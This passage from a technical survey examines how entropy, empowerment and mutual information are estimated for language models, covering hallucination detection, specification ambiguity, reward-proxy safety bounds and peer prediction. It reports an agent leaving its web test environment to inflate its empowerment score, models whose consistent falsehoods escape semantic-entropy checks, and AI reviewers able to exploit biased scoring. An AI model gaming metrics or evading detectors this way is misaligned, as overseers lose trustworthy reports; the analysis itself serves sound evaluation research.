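The reference values that the paper calls ground truth are plug-in estimates, calculated by counting how often each action led to each later state in sampled trajectories. Counting tends to overestimate information. With three actions, 20 possible later states and 200 visits to a state, the first-order bias is 2 × 19/400 = 0.095 nats, or 0.14 bits, while the paper's values for these games are often only a few tenths of a bit. Because both methods rely on sampled trajectories, they may share some errors, which would raise the correlation.

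EELMA's clearest advantage is with varied language. When another model rephrased the observations, the counting method treated each wording as a new state, and its typical error in the Tower of Hanoi was 0.44 bits. EELMA's typical error was 0.13 bits, slightly less than with the original wording.

### Web browsing and customer service

The case for using empowerment to evaluate agents rests partly on a theorem linking it to an agent's average reward over many goals. The theorem assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over all states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it favours actions with higher expected reward according to a specific formula. Real tasks rarely meet these conditions. In an online shop, for example, only a few of the reachable pages complete the customer's request.

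The researchers applied EELMA to four language models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. WebArena has no reference values, so they compared the estimates with task reward. The rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the sites, with only four models on each, and there was no clear relationship on the fourth. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, it was 0.39. Even if the 16 combinations were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.7. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, did worse.

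Some high scores came from unwanted behaviour. On a simulated copy of Reddit, one model left the test environment for outside websites in 41% of its attempts, which raised its estimated empowerment without helping it complete the tasks. In a customer-service test, three models' scores matched their order of performance on airline tasks but reversed it on retail tasks, where all three nearly always failed. The weaker models made many kinds of invalid request, and each kind produced a different error message, so their actions predicted what came next even though this information had nothing to do with completing the task.

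In another experiment, an agent had to find login details before it could use a shop's administration pages. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent entered valid details and −0.094 bits when it entered invalid ones. The researchers propose using such jumps to flag when an agent gains access to new resources.

For a given state and action, however, the true quantity is a KL divergence and cannot be negative. The average estimate over 265 invalid password entries was −0.152 bits. Unless this is noise, the bias for those entries is at least 0.15 bits, more than the 0.09-bit difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on one of the sites. The published error bars show the variation between repeated trainings of EELMA, so they do not include such a bias. The method does not guarantee that the bias is the same for every agent, so the bias could also change the ranking.

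### Summaries passed between models

Some AI systems use a small model to summarise documents for a larger one. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much information a summary keeps about its document, given the question it should help answer. The formula is the same as the one for reasoning, with N documents in place of the 16 pieces of reasoning. The paper calls the estimator unbiased but also states that it cannot exceed ln N. An estimator with that limit is too low on average whenever the true value is above ln N, so it cannot be unbiased in general.

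He and colleagues found that the estimates stopped rising for their largest models on a medical dataset, and at only 3 billion parameters on a financial one. A ceiling on the estimate would produce this pattern. The medical dataset contains 20 patient histories. If each counts as one document, the ceiling is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and summaries that gave only the patient's name could reach it. Near the ceiling, the estimate shows that a summary can be matched to its document, but not how much of the content it keeps.

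The same problem affects their measure of efficiency, information per token. They report that a 7-billion-parameter model conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token as a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and that its summaries were 4.6 times shorter. The total information was therefore only about 1.2 times as high, and most of the gain came from shorter summaries.

A different model supplied the probabilities for most of the results. This still gives a lower bound on average, so the choice of comparison documents is a larger concern. Measuring information given the question requires comparison documents about which someone could have asked the same question. If a question names a patient, it already identifies the document, so the true conditional information is close to zero, and comparing the document with other patients' records measures something else. Even so, information per token had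 a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so it may be useful for ranking summarisers.

### Token entropies used as mutual information

*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts DPO training using what it calls the mutual information between a prompt and a response. This is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution without the prompt, averaged over every position in the response, minus the same average with the prompt.

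The formula resembles H(Y) − H(Y|X), but the result is not mutual information, because it describes one prompt and response rather than an average over many. The entropy without a prompt is also not H(Y), the entropy of the response distribution averaged over prompts, because a model may respond differently without a prompt than it does on average with one.

Suppose a one-word response is almost certainly "yes" without a prompt and almost certainly "no" with a particular prompt. Both entropies are close to zero, so the entropy without the prompt minus the entropy with it is also close to zero, even though the prompt reversed the answer. If a prompt instead made "yes" and "no" equally likely, the difference would be about −0.69 nats. Mutual information cannot be negative, and neither can the values in this method, because it raises them to the power 1.5 to calculate training weights.

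The number may still be useful for training. Zhao and colleagues use it to reduce the weight of whichever response in a pair has the higher value, and their full method also adjusts the size of the training steps. For one Qwen model, the share of safe responses to a set of harmful requests rose from 84.0% with ordinary DPO to 92.0% with the full method. The weights alone raised it to 85.3%, and the step-size adjustment alone raised it to 86.6%. Most of the improvement therefore depends on combining the two, and none of it requires the weights to measure mutual information.

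## Semantic entropy from a few sampled answers

Language models often make up answers to questions they can't answer correctly, and the made-up answer may change from one sample to the next. Semantic entropy uses this inconsistency to flag made-up answers without labels showing which answers are right. Answers to a question usually have far fewer plausible meanings than possible texts, so this entropy is easier to estimate than most of those above. But users typically sample only about ten answers per question.

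### From ten answers to one number

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

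The procedure starts by asking a model the same question ten times. Another language model then checks whether pairs of answers entail each other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass this test if the question asks for the capital of France. Each answer joins the first group whose first member it matches, or starts a new group if it matches none. The final step is to compute the entropy of the answers' distribution across groups. Groups of 6, 3 and 1 answers give an entropy of 0.90 nats.

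This calculation uses the share of answers in each group, so it is a plug-in estimate. The version with log-probabilities weights each group by the total probability of its answers, divided by the total for all groups. Long texts have very low probabilities regardless of their meaning, so Farquhar and colleagues use the average log-probability per token. They acknowledge that this adjustment has little theoretical justification.

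Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers. Entropy that ignored meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. Semantic entropy did about as well without log-probabilities as with them.

### What ten answers miss

Ten answers can form at most ten groups, so the estimate cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If a model has 20 equally likely answers with different meanings, the true entropy is 3.00 nats, but the estimate from ten samples averages 2.01 nats. In a test on biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues used only four answers per question, which lowers the maximum to 1.39 nats.

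When the true entropy is low, an estimate from a few samples can be zero. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, so its entropy is 0.33 nats. Ten samples will miss the rarer answer 35% of the time, and the estimate is then zero.

Log-probabilities do not solve either problem, because a meaning missing from the sample gets no weight in either version. McCabe and colleagues found that the two versions assigned almost the same probabilities to the groups, with an average KL divergence below 0.02 nats for every model and dataset. Log-probabilities helped mainly when a very rare meaning appeared in the sample, because they reduced its weight.

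### Errors against a hundred-answer reference

McCabe and colleagues measured the error of ten-answer estimates for five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Since the true entropies were unknown, they used the log-probability version with 100 answers as a stand-in. Besides the plug-in and Chao–Shen estimators, they tested a hybrid that also corrects for unseen meanings. The hybrid estimates the total number of meanings in two ways, from the groups that appear only once and from the strength of entailment between answers, and uses the larger figure. If all ten answers differ, which leaves Chao–Shen undefined, it uses the entailment figure alone. The table gives the mean-square error for each dataset, averaged over the five models:

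| Dataset | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (general knowledge) | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO (questions with several right answers) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

On BioASQ, the plug-in estimate was typically off by 1.3 nats, more than half its maximum possible value. The hybrid had the lowest error for every model and dataset, but was still typically off by 0.9 nats on BioASQ.

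The corrections can also overestimate entropy. A meaning with a probability of 1% appears once in ten answers about 9% of the time. When it does, the plug-in estimate is 0.33 nats and the Chao–Shen estimate is 0.53, but the true entropy is 0.06. McCabe and colleagues found three such questions for one model, where the hybrid estimate was at least ten times the reference value.

The stand-in is also biased downward. For 100 equally likely meanings, a plug-in estimate from 100 answers averages 4.04 nats, while the true entropy is 4.61. McCabe and colleagues defend the stand-in by showing that new batches of ten answers add little information well before the hundredth answer. This supports using it for questions with a few common meanings, but many very rare meanings could also add little information per batch. If the stand-in is too low, the plug-in estimator's true errors are probably larger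 than those in the table.

McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, avoided this problem by simulating 72 known distributions. With ten samples, the plug-in estimator's root-mean-square error averaged 0.35 nats for distributions with at most ten categories and 1.18 nats for those with 20 to 50. Chao–Shen's errors were 0.29 and 0.69 nats. SENECA, their own estimator, starts with a guess at the total probability of the unseen categories. It then calculates how much probability a sample of this size would be expected to miss if the guess were right, and adjusts the guess until the two match. Its errors were 0.28 and 0.52 nats, so even the best of these methods is typically off by about half a nat when there are many meanings.

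### A Bayesian estimator that decides when to stop

In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) start with a prior, which describes how plausible different probabilities are before any answers are sampled. They update it with the number of answers in each group and report the average entropy under the updated distribution. If the prior allows two meanings and treats every split between them as equally plausible, ten answers with the same meaning give an estimate of 0.25 nats instead of zero. With five possible meanings, the same ten answers would give 0.84 nats.

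The result therefore depends heavily on how many meanings the prior allows. Ciosek and colleagues learn this part of the prior from 200 training questions per dataset, so the estimates may be less accurate for other kinds of questions.

Log-probabilities then narrow the range of possible entropy values. A meaning's probability is at least the total probability of the distinct sampled texts that express it. If one sampled answer has a probability of 0.95 and there are at most ten meanings, the entropy cannot exceed 0.31 nats, so a single answer can show that the entropy is low. The constraint is weaker for long answers, because a model can phrase them in many ways and each phrasing has a low probability.

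The updated distribution also has a variance, and the method keeps sampling answers until this falls below a chosen level. Harder questions therefore get more answers. On average, the method needed 59% as many answers as the estimators of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC. Even with a fixed number of answers per question, it had an advantage, which was largest for very small samples. These are the average AUROCs over three models and four datasets:

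| Answers per question | Plug-in | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Because AUROC depends only on order, the savings may not carry over to a user who needs the value in nats.

### Why a biased estimate can still rank questions

With two answers, the plug-in estimate can only be 0 or 0.69 nats, yet it has an AUROC of 0.68. Its average is ln 2 times the probability that two answers differ in meaning. For 20 equally likely meanings, this average is 0.66 nats, far below the true entropy of 3.00. But the probability that two answers differ also measures how varied the answers are, and it often ranks questions in a similar order to entropy.

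Better entropy estimates have brought only small gains in detection. In McCabe and Huang's test on five language models and six datasets, five corrected estimators did slightly better than the usual versions of semantic entropy, but the overall AUROCs of the five were within 0.0006 of each other. One of them, the James–Stein estimator, had an average error of 1.10 nats in the simulations with 20 or more categories, twice that of SENECA.

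McCabe and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked eleven detection methods. Chao–Shen had a lower error than the plug-in estimator on every dataset, but both ranked between seventh and eleventh, as did the log-probability version. The hybrid entropy came fourth or fifth. One of the top methods only estimated the number of meanings. An entropy that ignored meaning came third or fourth, ahead of ordinary semantic entropy, whereas Farquhar and colleagues found the reverse. The benefit of grouping answers by meaning may therefore depend on the models, the questions or the implementation.

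Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, also found that a more accurate estimate can be worse at detecting wrong answers. With ten answers, the number of groups in the sample differed from the number in 100 answers by 3.65 on average, and their own estimator reduced this error to 3.01. But the simple count detected wrong answers slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.70 compared with 0.69. Such a small difference deserves little weight, because the paper also reports 0.65 for discrete semantic entropy and 0.70 for plug-in entropy, although the two measures are the same by its own definition.

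The estimates can also rank questions in the wrong order. Suppose a model gives two equally likely answers to question A. On question B, it gives one answer 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of 1,000 rare answers at random. The true entropies are 0.69 nats for A and 1.02 for B, but the plug-in estimates from ten answers average 0.64 and 0.32, and they usually rank A above B.

For detecting errors, however, the reversed order may be better. The model's most common answer has a probability of 90% on question B and only 50% on question A, so its answer to A may well be less reliable. This may be one reason more accurate entropies do not always detect more errors. Entropy is also a poor guide when a question has many right answers. For example, POTATO includes a request to name a piece by Beethoven, which has several hundred correct answers.

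Rankings also become unreliable when questions have different numbers of sampled answers, because the maximum possible estimate depends on that number. A threshold of 1.7 nats, chosen using ten answers per question, would never trigger an alarm with five, because the estimate could not exceed 1.61 nats.

### Grouping errors

All these calculations assume that the answers are grouped correctly. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when a television service launched. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. The procedure put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. If a third of the answers give only the year, the estimate approaches 0.64 nats as the number of answers grows, although a user would probably consider all the answers the same.

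McCabe and colleagues compared automatic groupings with a person's for about 100 answers to each POTATO question. For questions where the person saw only one meaning, the entailment model's grouping matched the person's on 89% of pairs. Wrongly putting 6% of the answers in a second group would produce about that much disagreement and raise the entropy from zero to 0.23 nats. Ciosek and colleagues found that the original code occasionally put identical answers into different groups because of errors by the entailment model. Grouping can also wrongly merge answers that differ in an important detail, which makes the entropy too low. Comparing an estimate with the hundred-answer reference doesn't reveal either error, because the reference relies on the same grouping method.

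Random grouping errors can be corrected if their rates are known. Suppose a model labels 90% of answer pairs with the same meaning as matching, but also 20% of pairs with different meanings. If it labels 77.4% of all pairs as matching, the true share is (0.774 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 82%. If there are only two meanings, their probabilities are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33 nats. This calculation doesn't require assigning individual answers to groups.

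*Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (Yu and Liu, 2026) extends this method to more meanings by using larger sets of answers. The paper proves that the extended method can recover the entropy even in some cases where the judgments are too weak to group the answers reliably. The estimate improves more slowly when more of the meanings can be rare. The proof assumes that the error rates are known and that errors on different pairs are independent. The date example breaks the second assumption, because the grouping model may make the same mistake whenever it compares a year with a full date. More answers would then repeat the error instead of averaging it out.

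### Consistently wrong answers

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined questions for which all of a model's sampled answers fell into one group. Across two models and two datasets, 14% to 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong. The estimated semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.50.

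For some of these questions, the sample may have missed an answer with a second meaning, and more answers would reveal it. For others, the model's true semantic entropy is close to zero, and no number of answers would distinguish them from questions the model reliably gets right.

Ma and colleagues propose a score based on logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. On the unanimous answers, this score had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, better than chance but still weak. They caution that logits are an imperfect measure of confidence because training does not directly control their overall size.

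Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address models that are confidently wrong, including those whose training has led them to mislead users systematically. If a model tells the same lie every time, its semantic entropy is zero, so even a perfect estimator would return zero.

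## Measures of how well a specification pins down behaviour

A model's answers can also vary because the request was unclear. This is easier to study for programs than for prose, since anyone can run two programs and compare their outputs. Several metrics use such comparisons to measure the quality of a specification.

### The entropy of generated programs

Jia and colleagues sample 20 programs per task, group them by comparing them on test inputs the model proposes, and use the entropy of the groups to measure the task's ambiguity. One task was to swap the case of all letters and replace all vowels. The model did both in 10% of samples and swapped the case of consonants only in the other 90%, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. With 20 programs, the estimate cannot exceed ln 20, or 3.00 nats, and it has the same downward bias as semantic entropy.

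Their tool, SpecFix, rewrites a task description to lower this entropy and to make more programs pass the examples in the description. They tested it with three models from 2024 on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Average entropy was between 0.11 and 0.21 before the rewriting and between 0.01 and 0.03 after it. SpecFix changed 24% of the descriptions, and for those, the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose by 15 percentage points on average.

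Lowering the entropy contributed little to this improvement. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, it alone raised the pass rate by only 0.9%, compared with 4.2% for making programs fit the examples and 6.8% for doing both. The examples are direct evidence of what the author wanted, whereas the entropy measures only how much the programs differ.

A model's programs can also differ when the task is clear. Kobalczyk and colleagues call a task ambiguous if some solutions meet all its stated requirements but are not what its author wants. Ambiguity in this sense is a property of the task, while the variation among a model's programs also depends on how hard the task is for the model. ClarifyGPT, an earlier tool, flags a task as ambiguous whenever the entropy is above zero, so its result depends on the sample size. If a model makes a mistake 1% of the time on a clear task, ClarifyGPT will wrongly flag the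 task 18% of the time with 20 programs and 63% of the time with 100.

The entropy estimate also depends on the choice of test inputs. If two readings of a task lead to different outputs on 1% of inputs, 20 random inputs will miss the difference 82% of the time, giving an entropy of zero. Entropy also ignores the size of a difference. An even split between two groups gives 0.693 nats whether the groups disagree on one rare input or on all of them. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) adds the distance between groups to the score.

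### When every program makes the same mistake

A model may always follow the same reading of an ambiguous task. Jia and colleagues give the example of a task to delete repeating connections from a network, which could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once or keeping the first copy of each. An example in the description showed that the author meant the first reading, but all 20 programs followed the second, so the entropy was zero even though every program was wrong.

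Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 consistently produced a single wrong behaviour. This happened on about 3% of HumanEval tasks, 11% of MBPP tasks and 32% of tasks in LiveCodeBench, a harder set. Making the task descriptions ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory raised the rate by a factor of up to 5.5, and on MBPP from about 10% to over 50%. Zero entropy is therefore common for unclear tasks as well as clear ones.

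More samples can show that a model has only one reading, but not that the reading is correct. Richter and Papadakis give a formula for the first part. If k programs all behave alike, where

k = ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up,

then the chance that another program would behave differently is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 20 identical programs limit this chance only to 14%. Limiting it to 1% takes 299 programs.

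If a task has one correct behaviour and the largest group of programs that behave alike contains 70% of a model's programs, at least 30% of the programs must be wrong. Researchers can check whether entropy detects ambiguity by using tasks whose ambiguity they know. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) provides 5,216 deliberately ambiguous requirements for 1,304 programming tasks, and a good measure should score these higher than the original requirements.

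### Choosing a question by its information gain

Once a task looks ambiguous, the natural next step is to ask the user a question. Kobalczyk and colleagues choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average drop in uncertainty about the solution once the answer is known:

gain = H(solution) − H(solution | answer)

The gain is the mutual information between solution and answer, so it equals H(answer) − H(answer | solution). Each candidate solution determines the answer, so the last term is zero and the gain equals the entropy of the answer. The method samples 20 solutions and five questions, works out the answer each solution implies to each question, and asks the question whose answers have the highest entropy. A yes-or-no question has a maximum gain of 0.693 nats, which it reaches when it splits the solutions evenly.

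Rewriting the gain this way makes it much easier to estimate, because a yes-or-no question has only two answers, while the number of possible solutions may be enormous. With 20 independent samples, the plug-in bias is about 0.025 nats, too small to obscure the difference between an even split (0.693 nats) and a 90–10 split (0.325 nats).

In an animal-guessing game, the average estimated gain over 330 questions rose from 0.57 with 10 sampled animals to 0.60 with 30. If these figures are in nats, the bias formula predicts almost exactly this rise. When the prompt did not ask for a diverse list, the estimate rose from 0.46 to 0.58. Bias alone cannot explain that much, so the smaller lists were probably also less varied than the full range of possible animals.

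The questions helped in programming tasks, where the correct program supplied the answers in place of a user. On 48 HumanEval tasks, four yes-or-no questions chosen by information gain raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 45% to 86%. Questions that the model proposed without this selection raised it from 44% to 71%. With GPT-4o-mini, the two methods reached 82% and 80% respectively on HumanEval, but 75% and 63% on harder problems. Each answer also becomes a test that later programs must pass, which helps even when a task is clear but difficult, so not all of the improvement comes from resolving ambiguity.

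The estimated gain is only as good as the sampled solutions. In the guessing game, the model's final guesses scored from 0 to 10 depending on how highly they ranked the right animal. With GPT-3.5-turbo, treating all sampled animals as equally likely gave an average of 6.2 after ten questions, while weighting them by the model's log-probabilities gave 4.1, evidently because those probabilities were a poor guide to what the other player had in mind. If all 20 sampled programs share a wrong reading, every question has an estimated gain of zero, including the one that would reveal the mistake.

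### A specification for moving databases

Larger specifications involve many separate decisions. Grynets and colleagues define a specification's determinacy as the share of these decisions that come out the same in every conforming implementation. They estimated determinacy from how often different language models, working separately, made the same choices, because no one can list every conforming implementation.

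The specification has 18 documents, about 62,000 tokens, and covers moving a database from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The same models converted the same 75 pieces of code with and without the specification. A third condition, which arose from an error in an early run, supplied only part of the specification.

| | No specification | Part of it | Full specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that loads cleanly, two models | 72.0% | 87.5% | 97.3% |
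| Output that loads cleanly, three models | 60.0% | Not tested | 88.0% |
| Agreement, two models | 83.2% | 72.6% | 79.7% |
| Agreement, three models | 83.1% | Not tested | 83.8% |

The specification clearly helped the models write code that PostgreSQL accepts. Agreement hardly changed for three models and fell slightly for two. Partial instructions reduced agreement by more than ten points.

Code that loads may still do the wrong thing. Grynets and colleagues compared the data the converted code produced with the results from a live Oracle database. The code passed 19 of 42 checks both with and without the specification. With the specification, cases of wrong data fell from 11 to 7, but cases of missing database objects rose from 2 to 6.

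They also measured how much the results vary by chance, by running the same comparison three times on 25 of the 75 pieces of code. The measured effect of having the specification varied across runs by a median of 14.4 percentage points, and by as much as 32.7 for one type of decision. For another type, it went from +23.3 points to −9.3. They roughly estimate that effects below about 8 points are unreliable even with all 75 pieces, so the change from 83.1% to 83.8% can't be distinguished from zero.

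This led them to withdraw several earlier claims. An 18.7-point gain in agreement on what routines return was among those withdrawn, because the effect on that decision varied by 20.3 points between identical runs. They kept the claim of a 25-point gain in code that loads, because it varied by only about 13 points.

### Why agreement needs a control

The models' agreement rate was 83.8% with the specification and almost as high in the control without it, because the models share the same habits. A high agreement rate therefore does not show that the specification settles most decisions. For example, all the models chose the same error codes whether or not they had the specification. In the early run with missing documents, agreement on error codes was 97% although the models had never seen the rule. In a pilot study, a conventional conversion tool that does not read the specification made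 the same choices as three language models on every decision that the specification settled.

When Grynets and colleagues looked separately at the decisions the specification settles, they found no measurable gain in agreement on any of them. The models either would have made the same choice without the specification or often failed to follow the rule.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors are correlated, more strongly when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Agreement between models may therefore become weaker evidence about a specification as the models improve.

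Agreement can mislead even with a control. Suppose that without a rule, 90% of implementers make the usual choice and 10% choose an alternative, so two implementers picked at random agree 82% of the time. The specification then adds a rule requiring the alternative. If everyone ignores the rule, agreement stays at 82%. If the rule raises the share choosing the alternative to 50%, agreement falls to 50%, even though the rule has changed four choices in ten.

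Grynets and colleagues had recorded one revision as a success because it reduced disagreement between the models. But the models agreed more because both followed the rule in question less often. When the researchers later measured compliance, it had fallen from 57% to 50% for one model and from 20% to 3% for the other.

Compliance depends on how a rule is presented as well as what it says. Compliance with one identically worded rule was 23% when it appeared at the end of a document, 42% in the document's main table, and 34% in both places. Compliance can also do harm. An example in another rule led the models to write ten invalid declarations, whereas they wrote none without the specification.

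Disagreement between implementations can still help to find gaps in the specification. In the pilot, it pointed to twelve gaps, three of which had caused errors that PostgreSQL rejected. Finding mistakes that implementers share requires an independent standard of correctness. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) used such a standard to test programs from 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language on a million shared cases, and traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification.

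The migration study covers a few recent models and one specification, written for an invented scenario. The same documents might increase agreement more for models with weaker or more varied tendencies.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Measures of agreement compare implementations with each other, but not with what the author wanted. The quantity I(R;R̂) instead measures how much information a proxy reward R̂ carries about the designer's true reward R. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the I(R;R̂) needed for a very capable agent to be safe.

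Their agent knows its environment and chooses whatever policy gives the highest expected proxy reward. The bound depends on three numbers:

- The safety threshold v is the lowest average true reward that does not count as a catastrophe.
- The baseline b is the average true reward from optimising an objective unrelated to R, plus half its standard deviation.
- The attainability a describes how reliably an agent can bring about a particular outcome. For each outcome, take the highest probability the agent could achieve, averaged over the environments it might face. Then a is the largest of these values.

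If the agent's average true reward is at least v, then

I(R;R̂) ≥ (1/a) · [v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability v and one with probability b.

A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose each outcome is safe with probability b, independently of the others, and the outcomes are randomly divided into L groups. After the designer fixes the proxy, one group is selected at random, and only outcomes in that group are possible. The agent picks the possible outcome with the highest proxy reward. Since the designer does not know which group will be selected, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in every group.

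Without information about R, the first choice in a group is safe with probability b. By the data-processing inequality, raising this probability to v requires at least as much information about that group's rewards as the KL divergence in the formula. Rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group doesn't help with another, and the requirements add up to L times the divergence. Each outcome is possible with probability 1/L, so L = 1/a.

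For example, if v = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a = 10⁻⁶, the divergence is 1.614 nats, and the proxy must carry at least 1.6 million nats. This is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel.

Marklund and colleagues expect much larger requirements in practice. For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the divergence in the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. With v = 0.5, the divergence reaches a terabyte only if b is about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. The argument that the requirement is impossibly large therefore depends mainly on the value of a being extremely small.

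### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences violate this assumption because a preference such as "Do not cause a blackout" rules out a vast number of outcomes at once.

To allow for such generalisation, Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known classes. All outcomes in a class have the same reward, and rewards are independent between classes. The formula stays the same, except that *a* is now the attainability of a class. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same circumstances. If the outcomes in a class are always possible or impossible together, the class is no easier to reach than any one of them.

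The bound is much lower if outcomes in a class become possible independently. Suppose a class has a million outcomes, each possible with probability 10⁻⁶. At least one of them is then possible 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 1.6 million nats to 2.6. A single outcome that the agent can always bring about, such as shutting itself down, would reduce it to 1.6 nats. The real requirement might still be large in these cases, but the theorem would no longer show it.

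The theorem also assumes a fixed objective and an agent that optimises it fully. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any information budget above zero, some proxy within the budget gives better results than an uninformed policy if the agent optimises it gently enough. The proof uses a KL penalty like the one in RLHF and requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes do better than others. The theorem also does not cover cases where a designer corrects the proxy while the agent is running.

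A proxy can also carry enough information and still be unsafe. The objective −R would meet the requirement as easily as R, because mutual information ignores direction, as in the example of the assistant that does the opposite of its instructions.

### Why samples cannot certify the information

To estimate whether a proxy meets the requirement of 1.6 million nats, a developer would need pairs of true and proxy rewards. No one can collect these pairs, and a real project has only one designer, so it could supply at most one.

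Even if the developer could observe such pairs, N would need to have about 350,000 digits because of the 2 ln N + 5 limit on certified lower bounds. Assumptions could remove this second obstacle. If rewards were independent across outcomes, a developer who could observe them could measure the information about each outcome separately and add the results.

### Counting labels

An upper bound on I(R;R̂) is much easier to obtain, because the limit set by message length still applies. A proxy built only from n choices between two responses carries at most n bits of information about R. In the example above, a developer with one million such labels could not have a safe proxy, because the theorem requires at least 2.3 million bits. This conclusion depends on the theorem's assumptions and on values of a and b that no one knows how to measure, but it requires no estimate of mutual information.

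Mistakes in the labels lower the limit. If each label matches the designer's true preference 80% of the time, with independent errors, it carries at most 0.278 bits, as in the writing assistant example. Reaching 2.3 million bits would then take at least 8.4 million labels. Marklund and colleagues show that a message whose length varies with the designer's preferences can be shorter on average than the information it carries, but for 2.3 million bits the saving is at most about 23 bits.

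Pretraining complicates the count. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, much of which reveals what people want. The proxy then depends on human preferences through this text as well as through the labels. If W is the pretrained model, the correct bound is

I(R;R̂) ≤ I(R;W) + n bits

The labels limit what the later training can add, but the first term is unknown, for the same reason that I(R;R̂) is.

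The size of the reward model limits the total information it can carry from both sources. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each can carry at most 112 billion bits about anything. This limit is far above the 2.3 million bits required in the example, so it does not rule out a safe proxy. If a were 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶, the requirement would be 2.3 trillion bits, and no reward model of this size could meet it.

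Another approach is to treat the pretrained model as given and count only the information that the designer must add. The limit of n bits then holds again, but the uninformed baseline becomes an objective built from the pretrained model alone, which may already lead to much better outcomes than an arbitrary one. If b were 0.4 instead of 0.01, the requirement in the example would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 29,000. The agent would also learn from pretraining which outcomes people tend to judge alike, which makes it harder to justify assuming that rewards are independent.

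## Scoring reports without known answers

No one can compare a proxy reward with the designer's true reward. A smaller version of this problem arises whenever an AI system reports on something its users cannot check. For example, a developer who has a language model review thousands of long documents usually has no correct reviews to check its output against. Peer prediction scores such reports by comparing them with each other. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the idea in 2005, and some later versions reward a report for how much information it has in common with another report on the same task.

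### Paying for shared information

Suppose two AI reviewers independently judge whether summaries are accurate, and their honest verdicts follow the same table as the writing assistant. Both answer "accurate" 40% of the time, both answer "inaccurate" 40% of the time, and each of the two kinds of disagreement happens 10% of the time.

The simplest scheme rewards reviewers whenever they agree. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that this encourages reviewers to give the more common verdict too often. For a different set of summaries, most of them good, two honest reviewers might both answer "accurate" 80% of the time, both answer "inaccurate" 4% of the time, and disagree 16% of the time. An honest reviewer then agrees with an honest peer 84% of the time, but a reviewer that always answers "accurate" agrees with that peer 88% of the time.

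Rewarding mutual information removes this incentive, because a constant answer shares no information with anything. Other distortions don't help either. Distorted verdicts are derived from the honest ones, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot share more information with the peer's report than the honest verdicts do. In the first example, the honest verdicts share 0.193 nats, and no distortion can raise that. The argument holds even if the peer is dishonest, but it assumes that each reviewer applies one rule to every task.

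### Why biased estimates weaken the incentive

In practice, the scheme pays an estimate of the mutual information. If the estimator is unbiased, the average payment equals the true value and the guarantee still holds. But Paninski proved that Shannon's mutual information has no unbiased estimator from a fixed number of samples. A reporter can exploit the bias.

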